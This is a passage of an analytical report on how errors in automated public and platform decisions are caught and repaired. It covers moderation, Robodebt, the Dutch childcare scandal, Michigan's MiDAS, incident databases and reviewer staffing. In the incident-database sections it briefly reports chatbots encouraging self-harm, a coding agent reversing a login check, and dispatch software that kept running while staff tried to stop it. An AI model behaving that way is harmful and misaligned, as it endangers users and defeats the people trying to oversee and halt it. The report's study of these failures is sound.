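Moderators watch violence and abuse for a living, and the harm to some of them is well established. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Sama's moderators in Kenya did similar work for very low pay. When software removes a beheading video that nobody has reported, no moderator has to see it. The writer Charles Arthur, whom Heer quotes, observes that critics object whether people or machines do this work.

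How much automation spares moderators from disturbing material depends on which cases they still review. Most appeals over graphic posts and most borderline cases still go to people, so a smaller team could spend more of each day on disturbing material even as total exposure falls. Tired or distressed reviewers on tight quotas are also likely to make worse decisions on appeal. A platform that wants credit for sparing its workers could publish how many hours its own and its contractors' staff spend on graphic material.

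The evidence on speed is fairly good. Meta removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. No human workforce could check every upload that quickly. But automated systems also make mistakes at that speed, and a wrongly removed news video that is restored after a week has lost most of its audience.

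Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. In the example with a million removals, suppose that 90,000 were wrong and appeals restored 20,000, leaving 70,000 uncorrected. With 13% fewer mistakes there would be 78,300 wrong removals, and fewer would go uncorrected as long as appeals restored more than 8,300. The share of mistakes that appeals correct would have to fall from 22% to below 11% to cancel the gain. That is a steep drop, so Meta's systems may well leave users better off. But some staff say that corrections have become harder, which would lower this share. A falling reversal count would look like an improvement in Meta's reports whether the software had improved or users could no longer get their appeals heard.

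## Repairing national failures: Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

HMRC halted its faulty Child Benefit scheme after three months, but three other governments let wrong benefit decisions continue for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. The Dutch tax authority drove tens of thousands of families into financial trouble by reclaiming childcare benefit. Michigan's unemployment agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud in two years. Australia and the Netherlands were still paying compensation in late 2026.

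### What the software did and what people did

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, according to Beach's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), in which the Federal Court approved the latest compensation. The software applied a fixed rule. It spread a person's income from tax office records evenly over the fortnights it covered, then compared the result with what the person had declared to the benefits agency.

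Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then claims benefits in the second half and correctly declares no income. Averaging the wages over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. This averaging was unlawful because Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

Officials chose to require the student to explain the difference, and the department recorded a debt if the explanation was missing or insufficient. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

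The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) also used averages, but it treated a discrepancy as fraud. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), MiDAS averaged a claimant's whole income instead of looking at individual payslips, flagged even minor differences, and gave claimants ten days to respond. The agency then demanded roughly five times what it had paid them, because state law added a penalty of four times the overpayment.

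In the Netherlands the software did much less. From 2013 a self-learning model scored childcare benefit applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency.

The recovery rules caused most of the harm. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025) explains that Dutch benefits are always advances, which the state settles once it knows what a family was entitled to. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove paying the last €50 of their own contribution might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The authority also labelled some parents as having acted with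 intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

The Dutch repair figures do not separate parents the model selected from those staff found in other ways, so they can't be used to estimate the model's error rate, and it would be wrong to blame the model for all the harm.

### How the errors built up

All three systems reversed the burden of proof. An agency reclaiming money would normally have to show that it had overpaid, but here people had to show that it had not, sometimes with payslips or receipts from years earlier. Someone who had moved house, lost the paperwork or did not understand the letter was recorded the same way as someone who owed the money. The agencies could therefore count a missing reply as a confirmed debt, which made the schemes look more accurate than they were.

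The agencies had also taken staff out of the step where they could have caught the errors. Australian compliance officers used to investigate income discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting the employer, before raising a debt. Robodebt passed that work to the recipient. Law professor Michele Gilman told States Newsroom that in Michigan, the only way to get a person to look at a case was to appeal to an administrative law judge, and that even then nobody could explain the system's decision. Where staff did not review decisions before they took effect, the agencies must have caught almost none of the errors in time.

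Some employees objected. Colleen Taylor, an Australian compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to warn that it was claiming money people did not owe. In the Netherlands the same year, legal adviser Sandra Palmen wrote a memo concluding that the benefits office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not act on the memo, but Palmen is now the minister in charge of the repair.

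Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, according to Beach, but each decision cancelled only one person's debt. The department kept using the method. It did not appeal these losses to a court, where a defeat could have settled the law for everyone.

Beach quotes a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, which found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. The Commission also found that the minister then responsible had used the media in a way that discouraged criticism. Robodebt ran for almost three more years, about two-thirds of its life. If the debts arose at an even pace, stopping the scheme in January 2017 would have spared about 280,000 people.

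Outsiders ended all three practices. The Australian government conceded in court in November 2019 that it could not rely on averaging alone, the same month lawyers filed a class action. Dutch parents, their lawyers, journalists and two persistent members of parliament forced an inquiry, and the government resigned over its report in January 2021. Lawyers sued over MiDAS in 2015, and that year the agency stopped using it alone to decide fraud cases.

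### What the reviews found

In Michigan, a state review of about 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93%, affecting about 20,500 people, did not involve fraud. More than 40,000 people were accused, so at least half of the accusations were wrong even if every unreviewed case was sound. If the unreviewed cases had the same error rate, about 37,000 accusations would have been wrong. The true number is probably in between, because staff may have been involved in some of the unreviewed cases.

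Robodebt's error rate depends on what counts as an error. The government raised unlawful debts against all 433,000 people, so the procedural error rate was 100%. But when officials recalculated some of the debts lawfully, they found that some people owed at least as much as the government had taken. Beach does not give their number, so the share of people the government overcharged remains unknown. The government claimed A$1.763 billion in total, an average of about A$4,100 per person, and recovered A$751 million.

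In the Netherlands, parents had to apply by the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 applicants (63%) as victims, according to Palmen's (2026) progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*. Because parents chose whether to apply, this is not the error rate for everyone whose benefit the authority checked.

There were also errors in the repair. A quick first check decided which parents would get €30,000 straight away, and a slower assessment followed, using more records and a conversation with each parent. The slower assessment recognised about 14,740 victims whom the first check had missed, a third of all recognised victims.

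Another 5,286 applicants gave up after the first check turned them down and were never fully assessed. Palmen's figures imply that about 34,600 people carried on after a rejection and about 43% of them succeeded. If those who gave up had equally good cases, roughly 2,250 victims are missing from the count. That is probably too high, since people with weak cases had more reason to stop, but the number is unlikely to be zero. The government could call a random sample of 200 people who gave up and assess their files.

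### Proving the harm a second time

The Australian government found the unlawful debts in its own records and refunded or cancelled them, so most people did not have to apply. The first class action settlement, about A$112 million in 2021, did not require people to register. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action. The documents supported a much more serious claim, that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed in 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved this in June 2026.

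Claimants must do more under the second settlement. People whose money the government took can get A$1,750 without further evidence. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe as much as they had paid, get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone can choose an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

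About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), or at most 29% of those with unlawful debts. One objector had warned the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Although the original decisions cost little to make, checking evidence of harm is expensive. Running the scheme may cost up to A$60 million, or A$480 for each person registered, which is nearly half of a A$1,000 payment.

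Beach expected the last individual payments by the end of July 2028. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, puts the first in mid-2028. If both are right, the administrator will have only weeks to pay everyone, so the end date looks likely to slip.

The Dutch repair has taken far more work. According to *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the government's written answers to parliament, the recovery agency had the equivalent of 420 full-time staff in January 2021, 2,320 in January 2025 and 1,562 in January 2026. Averaging the January figures at the start and end of each year gives a total of about 8,000 staff-years over the five years. At 1,600 hours a year, that is about 185 hours for each applicant whose assessment was finished. This includes work on objections and on payments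 to children, but not work by municipalities, outside foundations, lawyers or the parents themselves.

Even so, the agency could not keep up. Courts ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. Parents filed 19,903 objections, and the agency had closed 11,200 of them by the end of 2025. Nearly half of those closed without a formal decision, often because the two sides settled. Parents won at least partly in 37% of the formal decisions. Paperwork caused some of the delay. In 2025, redacting and handing over a parent's file took an average of 91 days, and some files ran to more than a thousand pages.

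Parents whose losses exceeded the standard compensation can claim more, either through a government website or through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out the damages from each parent's account. The website can produce an offer within a month, while the foundation takes about three times as long. Four in five parents choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), perhaps because they would rather not submit another form to the government. Parents wait 180 days before the foundation takes up their claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), which cite the newspaper *Trouw*.

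The foundation finishes about 300 cases a month and needs to finish at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). That is about 10,000 cases over 15 months, which would take until the middle of 2029 at the present rate. In a newsletter, the foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, attributes its higher than expected costs partly to the number of documents the ministry wants as proof of harm. The repair thus repeats, in a milder form, the burden of proof that helped cause the scandal.

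The number of people to compensate may also grow. In November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions from Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The government has recognised 122,715 children and paid them an average of about €7,000. If higher courts extend the ruling to other families, paying each recognised child even another €7,000 would cost about €860 million.

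### The three cases side by side

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | 43,753 recognised parents and 122,715 children | More than 40,000 accused |
| Wrong decisions | Every averaged debt unlawful; share overcharged unknown | 63% of applicants recognised as victims | 93% of about 22,000 reviewed |
| Time to detection | Lawyers warned before launch; ended after more than four years | Internal memo in 2017; strict recovery rule ended in 2019 | About two years |
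| Time to repair | 2019 to at least mid-2028 | 2020 to end of 2027, if on schedule | 2015 to at least 2022 |
| Latest cost | Up to A$660 million in settlements, plus A$751 million to refund | €6.9 billion to end of 2025; €11.6 billion made available | Total unclear; main class action settled for $20 million |
| Who paid | Federal government, and claimants through a A$35 million litigation funder's fee | Central government | State government |

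Detecting the problem rarely took the longest. In Australia and the Netherlands, someone in or close to the government identified it years before the practice ended. Each repair is taking longer than the wrong decisions took to make, except the Dutch one, which is taking about as long. The last row leaves out what affected people lost before they were refunded, including interest on loans and the hours they spent arguing.

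### Did the repair cost more than the automation saved?

The cost of Robodebt depends on what is counted. The New Daily gives a total of more than A$2.4 billion. The A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts, the 2021 settlement and the maximum 2026 settlement add up to A$2.42 billion, so the figure probably includes about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. Dropping an unlawful claim is not a cost in the ordinary sense, and neither is returning the A$751 million to the people the government took it from. That leaves the settlements, at most A$660 million. The Royal Commission, the government's own lawyers and the staff who processed the refunds would add to that.

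On the averaged debts, the repair certainly cost more than the automation saved, because the government refunded those debts and so saved nothing. This is true whether the repair cost A$660 million or A$2.4 billion. The A$1.7 billion that the government had expected to save over five years from the package that included Robodebt is therefore the wrong figure to compare with the repair cost.

The whole scheme is harder to judge. Some people answered the letters with real payslips and turned out to owe money, and the government could lawfully keep what they repaid. They get nothing from the settlement. Beach does not say how much they repaid, so nobody can rule out that the scheme covered its cash costs. Even a cash surplus would not make it a success, given the deaths the settlement recognises.

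The Dutch cost is so large that the comparison is easier, although I know of no estimate of what the risk model saved.

 

To break even, the checks would have had to prevent €11.6 billion in improper payments. That is more than half of the roughly €22 billion the country paid out in 2025 in all such benefits, of which childcare benefit is only one. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget is heading towards €12 billion.

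Much of that money goes to things other than reversing wrong decisions. It comes to about €265,000 per recognised parent, while the average award after assessment was about €40,400. By the end of 2025, those awards had cost €1.7 billion. Payments to children added about €800 million, government repayment of private debts about €220 million, and settlements through the foundation about €130 million. Even if the €6.9 billion spent so far includes the €1.06 billion in public debts that the state wrote off, about €3 billion went on everything else, such as municipal support, former partners and the recovery agency. At an assumed €100,000 per staff-year, the agency's staff would account for about €800 million.

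Political choices also raised the total cost. The government set a minimum payment of €30,000, and about 60% of recognised parents received no more than that, though some had presumably lost less. The slow progress on additional damages suggests that calculating each loss exactly would have taken even more staff and made parents wait longer. Because the total reflects the recovery rules and the generosity of the compensation as well as the software, it would be misleading to set all of it against the savings from one risk model.

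The Michigan data do not allow a comparison of costs and savings. The $20 million settlement excludes the refunds, the cost of the staff who reviewed the cases and the cost of seven years of litigation. The savings are just as unclear, because penalties the agency collected from people who had done nothing wrong would have looked like income at the time.

Michigan now uses AI in another benefit programme, SNAP. Its health department told state senators in March 2026 that an AI tool would scan every case for likely errors before payment, according to States Newsroom. Staff remain responsible for the decisions, which MiDAS did not require. But a new federal law makes states pay a share of SNAP benefits based on their payment error rate, which does not count wrongful refusals. A tool that led staff to refuse too many applicants could therefore reduce both the total benefits and the state's share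 of them, and the applicants would again have to prove the mistake.

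## What incident databases can and cannot measure

Public inquiries documented what went wrong in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, but most failures never get an inquiry. To study failures more broadly, researchers mostly use three incident databases, which are public collections of harmful events involving AI: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. None of them can be used to calculate how often automated systems fail, and they contain very little about cleanup work.

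### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. An editor then attaches it to an existing entry or writes a new one. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. A new entry needs a specific event, a harm or near harm, adequate evidence, and an AI system without which the harm probably would not have happened in the same way. The editor adds a description of about 500 characters and names the system, its developer, the organisation that deployed it and whoever was harmed. Entries record allegations, and the editors do not rule on whether they are true.

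AIAAIC also reviews public submissions, but its scope is wider. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, point to an entry about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, which may not count as an incident under other definitions.

The OECD monitor relies on software to group and classify news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly have led to harm) or neither.

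| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the event | Volunteers and editors | Volunteers and editors | Software |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies | Incidents and, separately, hazards |
| Entries in mid-2026 | About 1,500 | About 2,250 | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards |
| Required field for who corrected the error | None | None | None |
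| Required field for how long correction took | None | None | None |

The AI Incident Database comes closest to recording cleanup. Its editors can attach a "response" (an action taken to investigate, contain, correct or compensate for the event) and a dated note about later developments. Both are optional. Entries normally carry the date of the event or the first harm, so without a dated note a researcher cannot work out how long the repair took. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* adds that neither this database nor AIAAIC records whether there was a human checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who bore the outcome.

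Robodebt has one entry in the AI Incident Database, which covers about 433,000 people. An editor could argue either way about including the HMRC scheme, which matched passenger records, because the guide defines AI by capabilities such as prediction and classification but allows a system to include rules, databases and human operators. The VA overrides probably don't qualify because they aren't tied to a specific harmful event, though a wrongly paid death benefit might. The newer *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) would exclude all three because it covers generative and physically autonomous systems but not other classifiers that make eligibility decisions.

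### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database:

- Detection: the harm happens and somebody can notice it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
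- Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

The cleaner's refused food benefit could fail to reach the database at any of these steps. She may not realise that the refusal is wrong. If she does, she may blame the caseworker instead of the payroll file. Even if she blames the software, she may never meet a journalist who would write about it.

If half of the harms that reach each filter pass it, then of 64 harms, 32 pass detection, 16 attribution, 8 recording, 4 disclosure and 2 capture, and one ends up in the database. At that rate, a system would need to cause about 44 separate harms to have an even chance of appearing there, so finding no entries for a product is weak evidence that it is reliable.

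The pass rate of one half at each filter is invented, and real rates must differ a great deal between kinds of harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to be recorded are dramatic, obviously involve AI, and affect English speakers who can make themselves heard. A fatal self-driving car crash is an example. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country is among the least likely. Because the pass rates multiply, differences at each filter produce a much larger difference overall. If 90% of crashes pass each of the six filters, 53% are recorded. If 20% of wrong benefit decisions pass each filter, one in 15,625 is recorded. A database would then contain about 8,300 crashes for every wrong benefit decision, even if the two were equally common.

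Which incidents get recorded also depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. Agarwal and Nene found that, as of May 2024, four named people had reported about half of the database's incidents, and that its most common sources were American and British news outlets.

The overlap between databases gives a rough idea of how much each one misses. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found 20 incidents in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title, six of which appeared in both. The capture-recapture formula gives 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 such incidents, of which the two databases together hold 30. The estimate would be too high if editors gave the same event different titles, and too low if both databases relied on the same newspapers. The estimate covers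 only publicly reported events, which have already passed the first four filters.

### Errors that staff fix quietly

When a caseworker corrects an error by retyping the wages, the error usually goes unrecorded. Even if the caseworker leaves a record, the agency has little reason to publish it.

Even a published correction may fall outside the database's scope. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that an invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court, but a private draft caught before use normally does not. They apply a similar rule to near harms. A voice-cloning scam interrupted by a bank employee counts as a near harm because the employee was outside the system. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually does not count, because its built-in safeguard worked. A reviewer whose job is to check every refusal letter looks more like the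 built-in safeguard, so on a strict reading the cleaner's refusal would not qualify if the reviewer caught it.

The exclusion is reasonable for a collection of harms, since editors could not process every office error, but it makes entries depend on released errors. The two invented systems have the same 2% released error rate, so they would be about equally likely to produce an entry, although one leaves staff twelve times as many errors to correct.

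### Why a count is not an error rate

The number of entries about a type of system is the product of the number of decisions it makes, the share of decisions that cause harm, and the share of harms that somebody records. An invented agency shows how far the count can move away from the middle term:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share that cause harm | 2% | 1.5% |
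| Harms | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of harms recorded | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Entries | 20 | 60 |

The number of entries in an incident database can triple even as a system becomes a quarter less likely to cause harm in each case. This could happen if the agency using the system doubles its caseload and newspaper coverage prompts more people to report harm.

Mengesha and colleagues examined conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and counted those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from eight to 77 in the OECD monitor.

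The researchers then estimated the number of conversations from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33% even though more people were harmed. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from one company's products to all chatbots. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty, their simulation gave a 59% chance that the rate had fallen while use grew and a 10% chance that both had risen, with the rest inconclusive.

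The same case shows that entries can differ widely in kind. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three were general accounts of a problem. Two of the general accounts raised the estimated number of harms for the year from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025. In the OECD monitor, removing duplicates and general accounts reduced the 77 entries to three individual cases.

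The OECD's duplicate entries arise partly because its software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so coverage of a lawsuit months after an event can create a second entry. Its counts are also hard to compare over time because, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, it uses a separate method for events before November 2024. A rise that spans that date may partly reflect the change in method. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses a more careful measure. It sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. That share can fall even as the number of events in the theme grows.

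### What researchers have learned from the entries

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied what happens after a harm becomes public. They analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 reports, and closely read the 48 incidents that editors had tagged with a response. About 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response, which requires an official acknowledgement from the developer or deployer. Most of the tagged reports contained reactions from victims, legislators and other outsiders, or comments that a journalist had obtained. Only five were official statements volunteered by a company, and none of those explained what the company would do differently.

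Responses were no more likely when it was clear who was responsible. One organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. In one case, a hospital's sepsis prediction tool made far more errors than its developer had advertised, and a spokesperson replied that customers could adjust the model themselves. Richards and colleagues stress that their data come almost entirely from English-language media, which favour surprising stories, and they avoid claims about AI harms in general. A company that repaired everything without telling a reporter would look the same in their data as one that did nothing.

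In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes. They combined the three databases into 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings to the US securities regulator by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after the event. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples.

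In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the event or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The matching method favors the companies because a general sentence about AI making mistakes can count as a warning, and nearly half of the valid matches relied on sentences about a company's AI as a whole. The study also leaves out government agencies, which do not file with the regulator, so its findings do not apply to most benefit systems.

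*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* searched 3,754 entries in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for incidents involving AI agents. After removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, it sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. Two coders independently classified a fifth of the incidents and agreed well. The 152 undetected failures mentioned earlier (22%) are errors that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people. In one, a coding agent reversed the logic of a login check, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went live with the fault.

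The true share could be higher or lower, because the databases rarely include failures that organisations caught internally or that nobody noticed. Adding the internally caught failures would lower the percentage and adding the unnoticed ones would raise it, but nobody knows which group is larger. The search also missed some relevant entries. A check of 280 entries it had passed over found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies about 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is good evidence that the list of failure types is fairly complete for publicly reported incidents.

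De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used a language model to identify 286 workplace incidents among 1,256 in the AI Incident Database. They concluded that 83% arose because the AI's character differed from what workers wanted, as when a lawyer needed a practical tool and got an imaginative one. That figure is less reliable than the others because the language model had to judge from news reports whether each incident would have happened with a different kind of AI, and the data on what workers wanted came from a separate survey of 202 workers.

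### Reporting that the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including those public bodies use to decide benefit claims, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes part of the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

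The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Few reports about benefit systems are therefore likely before 2028.

The public may not see the incident reports that providers file under the EU AI Act. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act does not require authorities to combine the reports or publish them. They also think its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious. A provider would have no duty to report errors that an agency's staff corrected in time. The laws in California and, from 2027, New York are narrower still, covering only the largest AI developers and mostly catastrophic events.

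Aviation has a much better system. Specialist investigators publish detailed findings, reporting schemes also collect near misses, and analysts can divide deaths by distance flown. According to the AI Incident Database, this kind of self-examination is partly responsible for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Compulsory reporting alone is not enough to measure failure rates. Medical device manufacturers must report serious malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports but warns against calculating failure rates from them.

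### Using the entries well

The databases are most useful for finding out what can go wrong. An agency preparing to plant errors in its reviewers' work, or to list the places where someone can correct a decision, will think mainly of the failures it has already had. Entries from other organisations can add others. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an Australian telecommunications company whose software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake, even as staff tried to stop it. A manager who reads about this incident might ask who in the agency can switch off its own software, how quickly, and who would pay for any wasted visits.

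An entry can also justify an audit. Suppose a neighbouring state's entry describes software that counted one month's wages twice. The cleaner's agency could spend an afternoon searching its own records for doubled months, then decide a random sample of claims again to look for related faults. The agency could estimate how common the problem was from the sample, but not from the entry.

Incident databases are less useful for learning what happened after an event. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's activity logs, and they recommend that companies keep such records for investigators. The databases would be much more useful for studying cleanup work if they also recorded who found the error, who corrected it and when, and roughly how many people had to act to fix it. Volunteers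 could find some of this information in news reports, at least for larger cases, but most of it is in the files of the organisations that ran the systems.

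## Assigning the cleanup work before launch

When an agency launches a system without deciding who will correct its errors, the work falls to whoever encounters an error first, often the person it harmed. The agency can most easily make these choices in the order they would come up as a wrong decision takes effect: who reviews the output, how much time and authority reviewers have, what stops the system, how much warning people get, and who pays.

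### Who reviews, and what they can change

An agency can assign the cleanup to the caseworkers who already handle the claims, a separate team of experienced reviewers, or temporary staff. Caseworkers know the cases but may not notice mistakes in data they entered themselves. A separate team costs more and takes people away from other work. HMRC found out too late that its temporary staff could not do the payroll check. An agency should therefore test each check with the people who will do it, and postpone the launch if they can't.

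Reviewers need knowledge of the rules as well as the power to apply them. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan who applied in August 2025 for Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state refused her in September, using the wrong income and stating that she was not disabled. Noon said the staff she rang knew nothing about the scheme she had applied to, which covers disabled people who work. Letting those staff override the refusal would have achieved little. Noon paid for her own medicines until the state approved her in January, after months of appeals with a lawyer's help.

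A reviewer also needs the authority to hold a decision while checking it, and a way to report suspected faults to someone who can change the software. If faults go unreported, staff will keep correcting the same error.

### What stops the system

KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions and Take Years* describes a defect in how Georgia's benefits system took back overpayments. Federal rules cap the deduction from a household's SNAP benefit at 20% or $20, whichever is higher, but the system took some households' entire benefit. Georgia identified the defect in April 2022, but a fix did not go live until February 2024, when officials were still planning a mass correction of past cases. The defect may have affected more than 25,000 cases. Georgia could have paused all the deductions in 2022 at little cost, since the families would still have owed the money.

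A stopping rule works best if the agency sets it as a number before launch. Suppose the software is normally wrong 8% of the time, and each week staff re-decide 100 randomly chosen cases without seeing the software's answers. The agency could pause the system whenever they find 15 or more errors. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance about once every 75 weeks. If the error rate doubled to 16%, the agency would pause the system within two weeks nearly nine times in ten.

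Re-deciding 100 cases a week at an hour each takes 100 hours, which many agencies would find too expensive. It is cheaper to track the number of calls per 100 open cases, which gave HMRC an early warning, and to re-decide a smaller random sample each month as a check. Either way, one named official needs the authority to pause the system, and that official's performance should not be judged on the savings.

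### Warning people first

Before stopping a benefit that someone already receives, an agency can send a letter and allow time to reply, as HMRC now does. If the benefit is $200 a month, a month's notice costs the agency $200 for each person who turns out to be ineligible, though it can recover some of that money. Stopping the payment at once takes $200 from each person who was entitled to it. If the two groups are the same size, the sums are equal, but the people who were entitled to the money are more likely to miss a rent payment.

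New applicants have no payment to protect, but an agency can check its records with them before it refuses them. A text message asking the cleaner whether her recorded income of $2,400 was right would probably have exposed the doubled month.

The letters also need testing before launch, because changing them later can be slow. Two advocacy groups sued Florida in 2023, alleging that its notices ending Medicaid coverage did not explain why. According to KFF Health News, the contractor Deloitte estimated that rewriting the notices would take about 28,000 hours. Florida's contract set aside 12,600 hours a year for all revisions. Deloitte later proposed a narrower rewrite that would take 12,000 hours.

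### How many reviewers

The number of reviewers an agency needs is

*W* = *F* × *t* ÷ *m*

where *F* is the number of flags per week, *t* the minutes per flag and *m* the productive minutes each worker has in a week. Someone paid for 40 hours may have only 25 for checking, after leave, training and meetings, so *m* is about 1,500.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a week and 800 are wrong. Its AI tool flags 640 of the wrong ones and 160 that are right. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors they check. If each reviewer has 1,500 minutes a week for this work, the agency needs 800 × 5 ÷ 1,500, or 2.7 reviewers, in a normal week, so it hires three. Then a rule change triples the number of applications and flags.

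| | Normal week | Flags triple, three reviewers | Flags triple, eight reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 800 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Flags | 800 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Flags checked | 800 | 900 | 2,400 |
| Errors corrected | 512 | 576 | 1,536 |
| **Catch rate** | 64% | 24% | 64% |
| **Released error rate** | 2.9% | 6.1% | 2.9% |

The middle column assumes that reviewers take flags in random order and that decisions they don't reach go out unchecked. The catch rate falls by more than half, even though neither the software nor any reviewer has got worse. It would also have fallen to 24% if the caseload had stayed the same but the number of flags had tripled because of more false alarms.

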